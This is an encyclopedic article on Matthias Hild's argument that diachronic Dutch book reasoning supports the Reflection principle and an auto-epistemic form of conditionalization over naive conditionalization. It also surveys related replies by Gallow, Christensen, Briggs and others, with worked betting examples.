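# Hild's "The Coherence Argument against Conditionalization"

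## Conditionalization and the betting argument of Lewis and Teller

In *The Coherence Argument Against Conditionalization* (*Synthese*, 1998), the philosopher Matthias Hild re-examines a well-known argument that anyone who plans to revise her beliefs other than by conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, exposes herself to a sure betting loss. Hild bases this kind of argument on a new coherence condition and concludes that it refutes the view it was meant to justify, that conditionalization is always the right response to evidence.

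### Credences and how they change

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree. A person's credence in a proposition is her degree of belief in it, a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The usual requirement on her credences at any one time is that they obey the axioms of probability: no credence is negative, a logical truth gets 1, and where p and q exclude one another the credence in "p or q" is the sum of the two. Write C(p) for her credence in p. Her conditional credence in p given e is then the fraction of her credence in e that falls on cases where p is true as well:

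C(p | e) = C(p & e) / C(e), where C(e) is greater than 0.

*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew 2019) gives the example of a meteorologist who knows that a hurricane has just hit one of four towns. Her credences are 0.60 for Panama City and 0.20 for Pensacola, which are in Florida, and 0.15 for Mobile and 0.05 for Biloxi, which are not. She is about to ask a friend whether the hurricane hit Florida. Her credence that it hit Florida is 0.80, so her conditional credence in Panama City given Florida is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. Conditionalization is the rule that someone who learns e, and nothing more, should set their new credence in each proposition p to their old conditional credence C(p | e). If the friend says yes, the meteorologist should therefore change her credences to 0.75 for Panama City, 0.25 for Pensacola, and 0 for the other two towns.

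The rule may look obvious, but it needs an argument because C(p | e) belongs to her opinions before the telephone call, and the rule concerns her opinions after it. The axioms constrain each set of opinions separately and do not connect them. Suppose she hears "Florida" and settles on 0.70 for Panama City and 0.30 for Pensacola. Her credences obey the axioms both before and after the call. Ian Hacking pointed to this gap in 1967 and Henry Kyburg did so again in 1978, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms recounts in *Coherence*. Hacking thought that no coherence argument could close it. Kyburg thought the omission was serious because the theory is of interest to science mainly for how evidence changes probabilities.

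One can read conditionalization as a norm for how a person actually changes her credences, for how she is disposed to change them, or for the plan she endorses in advance. Pettigrew separates the three and observes that the standard arguments apply primarily to plans and dispositions. The betting argument is about plans, which assign to each thing she might learn the credences she would then adopt.

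### Fair bets and Dutch books

An agent whose credence in p is 0.6 regards $0.60 as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if p is true, and she will buy or sell the bet at that price. The argument assumes that each additional dollar is worth as much to her as the last. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by her own credences, that together guarantee her a loss.

Skyrms illustrates the idea with a bookmaker who deals in contracts that pay a pound of gold. He prices contracts on the horses Stewball and Molly at one ounce each, but a contract on "Stewball or Molly" at four. A customer buys the two separate contracts, sells him the combined one, and gains two ounces whichever horse wins, because the bookmaker has put two prices on the same payoff. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, the founders of this line of thought, held that credences must obey the probability axioms because an agent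 who violates them can be exploited in this way. On Skyrms's reading, Ramsey treated the cunning customer only as a dramatic device, and the loss as a symptom of an inconsistency in how the agent values her options.

All of that concerns credences at a single time. A diachronic Dutch book is a set of bets offered at different times, each fair by the agent's credences when it is offered, that together guarantee a loss. It counts against the agent only if someone no better informed than she is could have planned it. Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* shows why this condition is needed. Suppose an agent with credence 0.6 in p buys a $1 bet on p for $0.60. Evidence then lowers her credence to 0.4, and she buys a $1 bet on not-p, also for $0.60. She has paid $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1. It would be absurd to conclude that credences should never fall from 0.6 to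 0.4. The evidence might have gone the other way, and then she would not have bought the second bet, so nobody who knew only what she knew could have arranged her loss beforehand.

That is also why the argument has to target a plan. A bookmaker who knows how the agent will respond to each piece of evidence can prepare his offers in advance. As Gallow remarks, an agent who picks her new credences at random avoids the Dutch book, so the argument only needs the further premise that an ideally rational agent follows some definite rule.

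### The proof

David Lewis devised the argument, but it reached print through Paul Teller. In a note to *Conditionalization and observation* (1973), Teller thanked Lewis for supplying it and wrote that the argument was "entirely his", with only the presentation and any defects of formulation being Teller's own. Lewis printed his own text in 1999, under the title *Why Conditionalize?*

Suppose that C(e) = 1/2 and C(p | e) = 0.6, and that the agent plans to have credence 0.4 in p if she learns e. A bookmaker who knows her plan first sells her two bets.

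The first bet pays $1 if p and e are both true. Her credence in the conjunction is 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30, so she pays $0.30. The second pays $0.60 if e is false. Her credence in that is 1/2, so she again pays $0.30. Together the two bets cost $0.60 and are equivalent to a single bet on p that stands only if e is true. She collects $1 if e and p are true, collects nothing if e is true and p is false, and gets her stake back if e is false. This equivalence holds in general, with the pair costing C(p & e) + C(p | e) × C(not-e), which equals C(p | e). De Finetti had used it to show that the fair price of a conditional bet must be the ratio given above. But as Hacking noted, the price of the pair and the price of the conditional bet are both quoted today.

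Lewis contributed the second stage. If the agent learns e, her credence in p becomes 0.4, and she will now sell the bookmaker a $1 bet on p for $0.40. If p is true, she collects $1 on the old bet and pays $1 on the new one, so the truth of p no longer matters to her. She bought at $0.60 and sold at $0.40, so she loses $0.20. If e is false, she gets her stake back, there is no second bet, and she breaks even.

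A plan that can lose money but never make any is bad enough for most purposes. Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, makes the loss certain by adding a side bet on e to the bookmaker's first offers. The bet pays $0.20 if e is true and costs her the fair price of $0.10.

| What turns out true | Conditional bet, bought at $0.60 | Bet on p, sold at $0.40 after learning e | Side bet on e | Agent's total |
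|---|---|---|---|---|
| e and p | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| e and not p | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| not e | $0 | no bet | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

In general, the sure loss is the gap between the conditional and planned credences, multiplied by C(e). The meteorologist who plans on 0.70 for Panama City instead of 0.75 would lose 0.05 × 0.80, or four cents on the dollar. If the planned credence is above C(p | e), the bookmaker reverses the two trades on p and leaves the side bet unchanged.

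The fault behind the arithmetic is the same as in the horse race. Skyrms explains in *Coherence* that one can bet on p on condition that e either by making the conditional bet now or by setting money aside and betting on p later if e comes true. An agent whose plan departs from conditionalization has committed herself to two different prices for what is in effect the same bet.

Patrick Maher objected in 1992 that she could see the trap and refuse the first offer. Skyrms answered that refusing does not help her, because the bookmaker can still return after she learns e and buy a bet on p from her for $0.40. By her present conditional credence, that bet is worth $0.60. She therefore expects refusal to cost her $0.20 with probability 1/2, an expected loss of $0.10, which equals the sure loss she was trying to avoid. If the bookmaker adds a tiny premium to every transaction, she will prefer the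 sure loss, since it comes with more premiums. The reply depends on the bookmaker coming back, but he has good reason to if he started with her credences and conditionalizes on e, because he then regards the later purchase as a bargain.

The argument favours conditionalization only if a bookmaker cannot do the same to people who conditionalize. Skyrms proved in 1987 that he cannot, provided that their credences obey the probability axioms and the learning is of the kind that Lewis assumed. Suppose an agent who conditionalizes plans to have credence 0.6 in p on learning e. If she would then accept a bet on p at $0.60, she would accept the same bet today at the same price, conditional on e. The bookmaker's whole strategy, including his later offers, therefore reduces to a package of bets that are all fair today, and de Finetti had already proved that no such package guarantees a loss to an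 agent whose credences are probabilities. Rescorla concludes in *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization* that the Dutch book theorem and its converse together show that conditionalization is the only update rule that avoids a diachronic Dutch book in this setting.

Rescorla also warns against confusing the mathematical theorems with the philosophical argument that people build on them. The argument depends on the further claim that a liability to lose money shows something wrong with an agent's beliefs, and not merely with her prospects as a gambler. Philosophers have grown more sceptical of this claim over the past few decades.

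### The partition premise

A restriction in the theorems themselves matters more for Hild. An agent's learning situation is the set of propositions any one of which might turn out to be all that she learns. Lewis and Skyrms both assume that this set is a partition, meaning that exactly one of its propositions must be true. The meteorologist's call fits this assumption, because her friend will tell her either that the storm hit Florida or that it did not. So do many everyday cases, such as Pettigrew's examples of stepping on digital scales, checking a bank balance and counting the spots on a ladybird.

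The bookmaker needs the premise because the bets he sells today depend on whether e is *true*, while the one he buys later depends on whether the agent has *learned* e. Only then does her credence in p move to 0.4. In a partition, e's being true and her learning it coincide, because if e is true, everything else she might have learned is false, so she learns e.

Without the premise, e can be true while she learns some other proposition compatible with it. Her conditional bet on p then stands, and she gets no refund. But because she has not learned e, her credence in p need not be 0.4, and the bookmaker may have no chance to buy the bet back cheaply. If p is true, she gains $0.40 on that bet. The bookmaker is no longer guaranteed a profit, and Hild's own argument begins with learning situations of this kind.

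The plan also fails in the opposite case, if she can "learn" e when e is false. She would then get her $0.60 back on the conditional bet and still have sold a bet on p for $0.40, which is pure profit if p is false. The proof therefore assumes what Rescorla (2016), in *On the Proper Formulation of Conditionalization*, calls a factive formulation of the rule, on which the proposition learned is always true. Rescorla prefers formulations that allow for error because he thinks they are a better foundation for how philosophers and scientists use Bayesian theory.

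Lewis idealized the learner to secure the premise that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. In a passage Gallow quotes, he described "a severely idealized, superhuman subject who runs no risk of mistaking his evidence". Such a subject learns one proposition from a set whose members "specify, in full detail, all the alternative courses of experience" open to him. Exactly one member of the set is true, because two different complete descriptions of the same stretch of experience cannot both be true, and one of them must be. Gallow adds that full detail is not quite enough. Someone with impaired hearing might have an experience that matches another person's in everything but sound, and a description of what the first person saw, touched and tasted would be true of both. Each description must therefore also include the condition that there was nothing more to the experience.

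The betting argument therefore establishes that an ideally rational agent conditionalizes *when her possible evidence forms a partition*. The stronger claim that she *always* conditionalizes follows only with the further premise that such an agent never learns anything outside a partition. On Gallow's reading, Lewis accepted both that premise and the stronger claim. Teller also accepted the stronger claim, but it is hard to tell whether he meant the betting argument to support it, since he offered other arguments for the same rule that don't mention what else the agent might have learned. Skyrms defended the proof against Maher but took the narrower view, writing that the result holds within "a very special epistemic model" and does not apply to situations that call for a different one.

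## Hild's argument, from a new coherence condition to a different update rule

Skyrms's caution leaves open what coherence requires of an agent whose possible evidence does not form a partition. Hild answers that question, but he starts with the sure-loss test of coherence, which by 1998 had drawn objections serious enough to weaken any conclusion that rested on it.

### Repairing the test

One objection is that a person can reasonably accept either of two bets but refuse the pair, whereas the loss in a Dutch book appears only when the bets are added together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a man with four dollars who needs two of them for his bus fare. He would stake two dollars on a chance of winning enough to buy a newspaper for the ride. Offered two such bets, he would take either but not both, because he would have to walk home if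 he lost both.

The standard repair is to state the payoffs in utility, meaning their value to the agent, instead of in dollars. This works only if utilities are additive, meaning that two bets held together are worth the sum of what each is worth alone. Frederic Schick challenged this assumption in 1986. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, avoids part of it by combining the bookmaker's opening bets into a single bet, so that the agent never has to accept several at once. But the agent's final loss is still the sum of what the first bet pays and what the later one pays.

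The other is Maher's objection that an agent who looks ahead will decline the first bet. Maher credits the point to Isaac Levi and compares the bookmaker's later offer to a tax. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 1/2 and someone offers you even odds on it, but you will owe tax on any winnings and cannot deduct a loss. You can refuse without contradicting your credence, because the tax makes the odds worse than even. In the same way, an agent who foresees what she will agree to tomorrow can include its cost when deciding whether to bet today.

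Skyrms replied that the bookmaker can come back anyway, and he also modelled the choice of an update rule as the first move in a game. The agent picks a rule, and then a bettor who shares her initial credences and conditionalizes decides whether to bet. If she conditionalizes too, their prices always match and neither expects to gain. If she picks another rule, he expects to profit at her expense, so she does better to conditionalize. This is a good reply within Lewis's model, but it depends on a second person's beliefs and persistence, when the question was whether the agent's own plan is coherent.

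Hild replaces the usual coherence condition, which he describes as game-theoretic, with a decision-theoretic one that he names the Diachronic Sure Thing Principle. Game theory deals with choices that depend on what other players do, while decision theory deals with one agent's choices under uncertainty. The name recalls Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which someone who would prefer an option whether or not an event occurred should prefer it before finding out.

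According to Hild, the new condition answers a large part of the standard objections. In particular, the argument no longer needs additive utilities, an assumption that causes trouble in the bus fare case. The new condition also makes it easier to prove the converse theorem, that people who follow the rule pass the test. The rest of the argument is still easiest to follow with bets in dollars.

### The argument for Reflection

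Hild first applies the improved argument to Reflection, a principle that Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. Under Reflection, your current credence in p should equal the expected value of your future credence in p, which is the average of the credences you might come to have, weighted by the probability of each. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle as treating one's future self as an expert. Van Fraassen's own version is stronger and entails the averaged one. It requires that, on the supposition that your future credence in p will be x, your current credence in p should be x.

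The meteorologist satisfies Reflection if she plans to conditionalize. She has credence 0.80 that her friend will say "Florida", which would raise her credence in Panama City to 0.75. She has credence 0.20 that he will say the opposite, which would lower it to 0. The weighted average is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is her present credence in Panama City.

Suppose an agent's credence in p is a and her expected future credence in p is b, where b is higher. Today a bookmaker buys from her, for $a, a bet that pays $1 if p is true. Tomorrow, when her credence has become x, he sells the same bet back to her for $x. The two bets on p cancel, and she has lost x − a. This is not a sure loss, since x might be lower than a. So today he also sells her side bets on what her credence will be, which together pay her $x whatever x turns out to be. Their fair price is the expected value of x, which is b. The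 side bets exactly cover tomorrow's purchase, so overall she receives $a and pays $b, losing b − a whatever x is.

Suppose her credence in p is 0.50 today, and she thinks it is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.30 tomorrow. Her expected future credence is 0.60. The side bets pay $0.90 in the first case and $0.30 in the second, and she buys them for $0.60.

| Credence tomorrow | Bet on p, sold today | Side bets, less their price | Bet on p, bought back tomorrow | Agent's total |
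|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.90 | −$0.10 |
| 0.30 | +$0.50 | −$0.30 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 |

If b is lower than a, the bookmaker reverses every transaction.

He must know the agent's credences to do any of this, an assumption that Rescorla attacks in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). Maher denies that Reflection binds people who expect drink or drugs to cloud their judgement. But Briggs observes that diachronic Dutch book arguments support both Reflection and conditionalization. Anyone who trusts this kind of argument for conditionalization therefore has the same reason to trust it for Reflection, unless some objection applies to only one of the two arguments, as Rescorla thinks his does.

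The two principles are compatible when the possible evidence forms a partition and the agent learns whichever e in it is true. By the law of total probability, C(p) is the sum, over every e in the partition, of C(p | e) × C(e). If e is true exactly when the agent learns it, then C(e) is also her credence that she will learn e, and the sum is her expected future credence in p. An agent who plans to conditionalize, and expects to carry out the plan, therefore satisfies Reflection. If e can be true without her learning it, C(e) may differ from her credence that she will learn e, and planning to conditionalize no longer guarantees that she satisfies Reflection.

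### Three cups

*Updating for Externalists* (Gallow 2018) illustrates the conflict with a guessing game. A ball is under one of three cups, and the player has credence 1/3 in each. She guesses cup 2. Her opponent Bonnie will lift an empty cup that the player did not guess. The player will therefore learn either only that the ball is not under cup 1 or only that it is not under cup 3. If the ball is under cup 2, both propositions are true, so they do not form a partition. The game has the same structure as the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show host opens a losing door.

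Suppose the player conditionalizes on whichever proposition she learns. Her credence in cup 2 given "not 1" is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2, and it is the same given "not 3". So whatever Bonnie does, the player's credence in cup 2 will rise to 1/2. She can work this out in advance, so her expected future credence is 1/2 while her current credence is 1/3, which violates Reflection.

The player gets accurate information and applies the textbook rule to it, with no drink or drug involved. Yet Maher suggests that regarding a coming change in one's credences as a learning experience is the same as satisfying Reflection with respect to it. By that standard, the player cannot regard her own move to 1/2 as learning.

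The bookmaker no longer needs side bets, because the player can end up with only one credence in cup 2. Before Bonnie lifts a cup, he pays the player her fair price of 1/3 of a dollar for a ticket that pays $1 if the ball is under cup 2. Afterwards he sells the ticket back to the player for 1/2 of a dollar.

| Where the ball is | Ticket sold at 1/3 | Ticket bought back at 1/2 | Player's total |
|---|---|---|---|
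| Under cup 2 | −2/3 | +1/2 | −1/6 |
| Under cup 1 or cup 3 | +1/3 | −1/2 | −1/6 |

He does not need to know which cup Bonnie lifted, since the price is 1/2 either way. Seeing the trap and refusing to sell would not help the player either. If he returns, she will still pay 1/2 for a ticket she now values at 1/3, so she expects to lose 1/6 anyway. Skyrms's reply in defense of conditionalization works equally well against conditionalization.

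Gallow argues that she cannot reasonably avoid the problem by changing her starting credence. Suppose she starts at 1/2, since she is sure to reach it, with 1/4 for each of the other cups. Conditionalizing would then take her to 2/3 whatever she learned. If she started at 2/3, it would take her to 4/5, and so on without end. In general, a credence of x in cup 2, with the rest split evenly between the other cups, becomes 2x/(1 + x), which equals x only when x is 0 or 1. She can therefore satisfy both principles only by being certain, before Bonnie touches a cup, that the ball is under cup 2 or certain that it is not, and no evidence supports either certainty.

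Hild concludes that Reflection is incompatible with conditionalization understood as a naive rule that applies in every learning situation. Gallow believes that Hild was the first to state this inconsistency explicitly. The coherence argument supports Reflection, so it defeats the naive rule. Someone can still insist on conditionalizing in the three-cup game, but only by denying that a rational agent avoids diachronic Dutch books. Without that premise, Lewis and Teller's proof doesn't support conditionalization in any situation.

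### Conditioning on what one has learned

The player goes wrong because she conditions only on "not 1" and ignores how she learned it. If the ball is under cup 3, Bonnie has to lift cup 1, but if it is under cup 2, she might have lifted cup 3 instead. So unless Bonnie always lifts cup 1 when free to choose, seeing an empty cup 1 is better evidence for cup 3 than for cup 2.

Under Hild's rule, an agent who learns e should set her credence in p to C(p | Te), where Te is the proposition that she has learned e and nothing more. Naive conditionalization would instead set it to C(p | e). Gallow reports that Hild calls this rule auto-epistemic conditionalization. The name fits because the agent conditions on a proposition about her own evidence.

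To apply the rule, the player needs a credence about which cup Bonnie lifts when the ball is under cup 2 and Bonnie could lift either of the others. Suppose the player thinks that Bonnie then tosses a fair coin. The player has credence 1/3 that the ball is under cup 3 and Bonnie lifts cup 1, and credence 1/6 that it is under cup 2 and Bonnie lifts cup 1. Her credence that she will see cup 1 lifted is therefore 1/2, and if she sees this, her new credence in cup 2 is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. The calculation is the same if Bonnie lifts cup 3. The player's credence in cup 2 stays at 1/3 whatever she sees, so the bookmaker gets nothing.

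Suppose instead she thinks that Bonnie always lifts cup 1 when the ball is under cup 2. If she sees cup 1 lifted, her credence that the ball is under cup 2 should become 1/2, as it would under naive conditionalization. If she sees cup 3 lifted, it should become 0, because Bonnie lifts cup 3 only when the ball is under cup 1. These outcomes have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so her expected future credence is 2/3 × 1/2, which is again 1/3.

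Any other habit of Bonnie's gives the same average. If Bonnie lifts cup 1 with probability q when the ball is under cup 2, the player's credence in cup 2 becomes q/(1 + q) after she lifts cup 1 and (1 − q)/(2 − q) after she lifts cup 3. These outcomes have probabilities (1 + q)/3 and (2 − q)/3, so the average is q/3 + (1 − q)/3 = 1/3.

The result does not depend on the game. Even when the things an agent might learn overlap, exactly one of them will be *all* that she learns, so the propositions Te always form a partition. With Te in place of e, both the law of total probability and Lewis's betting proof apply again. Hild also gives a diachronic Dutch book argument for the rule, which, as Gallow notes, assumes that the agent is certain she will respond as planned to whatever she learns.

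Hild's target is therefore narrower than his title suggests, because the agent still conditions, but on a different proposition. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) likewise traces the error in such puzzles to conditioning in a set of possibilities too simple to represent how the information was selected. A theorem in Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) links conditioning to Reflection more closely. It shows that a shift from one set of credences to any of several later ones can be represented as conditioning, in a suitable model, if and only if a general form of Reflection connects them.

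### When the two rules agree

The two rules often give the same result. For any possibility w in which e is true, conditioning on e gives w credence C(w)/C(e), while conditioning on Te gives it C(w) × C(Te | w)/C(Te). These are equal for every such w exactly when C(Te | w) is the same throughout e, meaning that the agent is equally likely to learn e whichever possibility within e is true. Statisticians who work on missing data call this condition "coarsening at random". The name refers to a process that reports a coarser version of the exact truth, where a given report is equally likely under every possibility it leaves open.

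*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern 2003) shows that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two of the possible observations can be true together. This is the same partition premise, derived without bets. When there are exactly two possible observations and they overlap, the condition must fail for at least one of them, unless the agent is already certain that both are true or certain that they are not both true. For example, Bonnie's habit of always lifting cup 1 makes naive conditionalization right about "not 1" and wrong about "not 3".

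Overlap can be harmless when more observations are possible. In a variant of the game, Bonnie may lift either of the two empty cups, including the one the player guessed, and picks between them with a fair coin. "Not 1" and "not 3" still overlap, but now Bonnie lifts cup 1 with probability 1/2 whether the ball is under cup 2 or cup 3. Seeing cup 1 empty should therefore raise the player's credence in cup 2 to 1/2, as naive conditionalization implies. Reflection also holds, because this possible rise is offset by the 1/3 chance that Bonnie lifts cup 2 and the player's credence in it drops to 0. The player may see the same empty cup in both games, but the right response depends on what else Bonnie could have shown her.

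Grünwald and Halpern describe a broader class of harmless cases, in which an agent has several sensors, each reporting the true member of its own partition, and chance selects the sensor independently of the facts it measures. Conditioning on the report is then correct, even though reports from different sensors can overlap. It fails in the original game because Bonnie's choice of cup depends on where the ball is.

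Unlike the naive rule, Hild's rule therefore requires an agent to have credences about how her evidence reaches her as well as about the world. Grünwald and Halpern point out that she may have no credences about how it reaches her. In a puzzle of van Fraassen's, a soldier named Judy Benjamin is lost and radios headquarters, which replies that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in a particular part of it. Before the call, she is unlikely to have listed the messages headquarters might send, let alone the circumstances in which it would send each one.

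## Replies to Hild and later work on the same problem

Hild's argument depends on there being learning situations in which some of the propositions an agent might learn are compatible. Someone who denies that such situations exist can accept all his reasoning about coherence and still conditionalize. Other philosophers grant that they exist but deny that a sure loss over time shows irrationality, and some set bets aside and ask which rule makes credences most accurate. Gallow discusses Hild by name, while several of the others came to the same problem independently.

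### Can possible evidence overlap?

Lewis's idealized subject, who learns a complete description of his experience, never faces overlapping evidence, but Gallow doubts that this subject sets a standard for anyone else. Someone who looks at the night sky may learn that Orion is visible without learning that exactly 1,157 stars are in view. It would be irrational for her to become certain of that number without counting, even if it were right. Perhaps she should have collected more evidence, but that is a separate failing. Gallow borrows Lara Buchak's example of a man with a sealed envelope, which he knows contains evidence either that his wife has been faithful or that she has not. He may be wrong to leave the envelope sealed, but as long as it stays sealed, it is not irrational for him to keep the same opinion of her.

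A less demanding defense of the partition premise is evidence internalism, the view that a person's evidence always settles what her total evidence is. Evidence externalism is the denial of this. If internalism is true and evidence is never false, then e is true exactly when Te is, where Te is again the proposition that she has learned e and nothing more. The propositions Te always form a partition, so her possible evidence does too, and Hild's rule always agrees with naive conditionalization. In the three-cup game, an internalist would say that "not 1" is only the strongest thing the player learns *about the ball*. She also learns that she has become certain of "not 1", and she knows that she won't become certain of both "not 1" and "not 3". On this view Hild's rule is correct, but he has no counterexample to conditionalization.

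Timothy Williamson uses an unmarked clock to argue against internalism. Suppose someone glimpses a distant clock with one hand and no marks on its face. The strongest thing she learns about the hand is that it lies somewhere from a to b. She also knows the limits of her eyesight: if the hand were exactly at b, she would not have learned that it is no further round than b. Suppose also that whenever she has a piece of evidence, she has the evidence that she has it. She has learned that the hand is no further than b, so she has learned that she has learned this. Given what she knows about her eyesight, it follows that the hand is not at b. She has therefore learned more than that the hand lies somewhere from a to b, which contradicts the assumption that this was the strongest thing she learned about it.

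Williamson concludes that people can have evidence without having evidence that they have it, which is incompatible with internalism. Bernhard Salow and Robert Stalnaker instead deny that she can know this about her eyesight. Gallow adds that crediting her with further evidence about her own state of mind does not help, because the contradiction concerns only what she learns about the hand.

Williamson also appeals to illusions. Someone looking at a red wall in white light has learned that the wall is red. If the wall is white and the light is red, she has not learned this, but her evidence doesn't rule out that she has. An internalist can reply that in either case she learns only that the wall *looks* red, but this reply risks scepticism about whether anyone ever learns the color of a wall.

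Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, argues that restricting what an agent can learn to appearances does not guarantee a partition. A woman about to turn on the radio might learn that it is raining in Singapore, but it might also be raining there without her learning it. Likewise, the radio might be reporting rain while she hears only static. She might also fail to learn facts about her own experience. For example, she might hear a reporter with a British accent pause before the word "Singapore" and notice neither the accent nor the pause. To rule out every overlap, she would have to be certain beforehand that she will notice everything about her experience that she could notice, and that experience will teach her nothing else. But small children presumably learn about the world before they have the concepts to describe their own experience,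 so it is hard to see why an adult should be certain that she never learns that way.

Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, distinguishes the history of a person's learning, which always forms a partition, from its content, which need not. Conditionalizing on the content therefore guarantees Reflection only if she also has access to the history. Weisberg thinks this requires too much introspection, and he concludes that neither Conditionalization nor Reflection entails the other.

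### What the word "evidence" covers

Hild's rule is to condition on the history. Gallow argues that this is a form of ordinary conditionalization if a person's total evidence is the strongest proposition of which she can rationally be certain. Someone who learns e and follows Hild's rule becomes certain of Te. If that is rational, then by this definition Te is her evidence, and she has conditionalized on it. Her possible evidence also forms a partition, so anyone who combines the rule with this definition is an internalist. Gallow distinguishes her "experiential evidence", which is e, from her "certainty evidence", which is the strongest proposition of which she can rationally be certain. In Hild's theory, only experiential evidence can overlap.

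The disagreement between Hild and an internalist is therefore largely verbal. They give the cup player the same advice but differ over which proposition to call her evidence. Whichever proposition we call her evidence, the Lewis–Teller argument does not adequately support a rule that ignores how evidence arrives, as Gallow shows with another example.

Suppose three versions of the same person, A, B and C, are waiting to enter a room. The room contains a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere. Inside, they will learn either the object's color or its shape, but not both. A friend who has already been in truthfully tells each of them which two things they might learn. Each still has credence 1/3 in each of the three possible objects.

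| Person | Might learn | Partition? | Credence in a green sphere after conditionalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "blue" or "green" | yes | 0 or 1/2 |
| B | "green" or "spherical" | no | 1/2 either way |
| C | "cubical" or "spherical" | yes | 0 or 1/2 |

By the Lewis–Teller argument, A must move to 1/2 on learning "green", and C must move to 1/2 on learning "spherical". If the right response depends only on a person's prior credences and what she learns, B must move to 1/2 in both cases. But then B is certain to go from 1/3 to 1/2, and a bookmaker can take a sixth of a dollar from B as he did from the cup player.

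The Lewis–Teller argument assumes that rational people are immune to such losses. Conditionalization, as philosophers usually understand it, implies that the right response depends only on prior credences and evidence. If cases like B's are possible, these claims cannot both be true. Gallow concludes that the argument is invalid, because anyone who accepts its premises has to reject the general rule it was meant to support. The argument doesn't even partially support the rule on the basis of cases where evidence does form a partition.

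Hild's rule avoids the conflict by letting A and B respond differently to the same news. A is sure to learn "green" if the object is green, so A's credence in a green sphere moves to 1/2. If the object is a green sphere, B might learn either its color or its shape. If B thinks these equally likely, learning "green" leaves B's credence at 1/3.

An internalist can say that B will learn either "I have the evidence that it is green" or "I have the evidence that it is spherical", which exclude each other. Gallow answers that this only moves the overlap to an earlier stage, the friend's remarks to A and B, which are both true if A and B are about to learn "green". Either someone waiting to hear a remark is in a learning situation where the possible pieces of evidence don't form a partition, or people can gain evidence outside any learning situation, where the betting argument does not apply.

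### Losing money without being irrational

David Christensen had rejected the betting premise in 1991, seven years before Hild's paper. He compared a person at different times with a married couple. If a husband's credence in rain is 0.5 and his wife's is 0.7, a bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on rain from him for $0.50, sell it to her for $0.70, and leave the household $0.20 poorer. Nobody infers that spouses must agree, and Christensen argued that a difference between a person's earlier and later credences is not necessarily any worse. Williamson agrees with Christensen when he considers a betting objection to his own account of inexact perception.

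This reply blocks both Hild's argument and the Lewis–Teller argument, so a defender of naive conditionalization needs other grounds for it. The defender must also answer a problem from Salow that doesn't involve money. As Gallow retells it, someone with credence 1/3 that she is popular wants to be more confident. She asks a friend who knows the truth to put a ball under cup 2 if she is popular, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows her an empty cup, but never lifts cup 2. As in the cup game, conditionalizing will raise her credence to 1/2 whether or not she is popular, and she can get as close to certainty as she likes by repeating the exercise. This is harder to dismiss than a gambling loss, because the fault lies in the inquiry itself. Salow concluded that externalism is false, since it permits such experiments. Gallow thinks an externalist can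 give up conditionalization instead.

Another way to protect conditionalization is to weaken Reflection. Adam Elga's work on the unmarked clock suggests deferring to your future self only after telling that self what its total evidence is. You may know now that your future self will respond rationally to its evidence, but that self may not know this if it is unsure what its evidence was. Conditionalization satisfies this weaker principle. In the cup game, the player's future self would return to 1/3 if told which proposition it had learned. Gallow objects that the missing information does not matter to cup 2. If conditionalization is correct, 1/2 is the right credence in cup 2 whichever proposition the player learns, so her future self can be certain that 1/2 is right, and she has no reason to wait before adopting it.

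Briggs argues that a Dutch book might reveal either incoherence, as it does in people who plan not to conditionalize, or only self-doubt, as it does in people who violate Reflection, such as those in Maher's cases of drink and drugs. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of agents who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Anna Mahtani objected in 2012 that Briggs's test for distinguishing the two faults sets too strict a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Even if the test works, it does not excuse the cup player, who violates Reflection even though she is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs derives the qualified principle from the probability axioms plus some idealizing assumptions, and those assumptions must exclude cases like hers.

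In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) do not cite Hild, but they test how far a lack of self-knowledge can excuse a violation of Reflection. Their agent is about to toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she will become certain of heads, and if tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is therefore 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5.

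They consider two agents who fit this description. The *unstable* agent always knows her own credences. She was earlier certain that the coin would not land heads without her noticing, but after tails she starts to take that possibility seriously. The *non-introspective* agent always believes that heads would make her certain of heads. After tails her credence in heads is 0.5, but she doesn't know this, and thinks it equally likely that she is certain of heads.

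| Betting set-up | Unstable agent | Non-introspective agent |
|---|---|---|
| She posts prices, and the bookmaker chooses his trades | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns her credence from her own prices |
| The bookmaker offers bets and adapts to her answers | Sure loss | Sure loss, unless she learns her credence from her own answers |
| The bookmaker fixes all his offers in advance | Sure loss | No sure loss |

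When the agent posts prices, the bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for $0.50 before the toss. If she posts $1 after the toss, the coin has landed heads, and she loses $0.50 on the ticket. If she posts $0.50, the coin has landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for $1 in total, and she again loses $0.50 overall. The non-introspective agent can avoid the loss by noticing her own price and working out that the coin landed tails, but then her violation of Reflection disappears as soon as she acts.

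Zollman and Dorst think violating Reflection may still be reasonable if she cannot correct herself in this way. She could satisfy the principle by ignoring the news when the coin lands heads, but she would do at least as well in every decision, and better in some, if she didn't ignore it.

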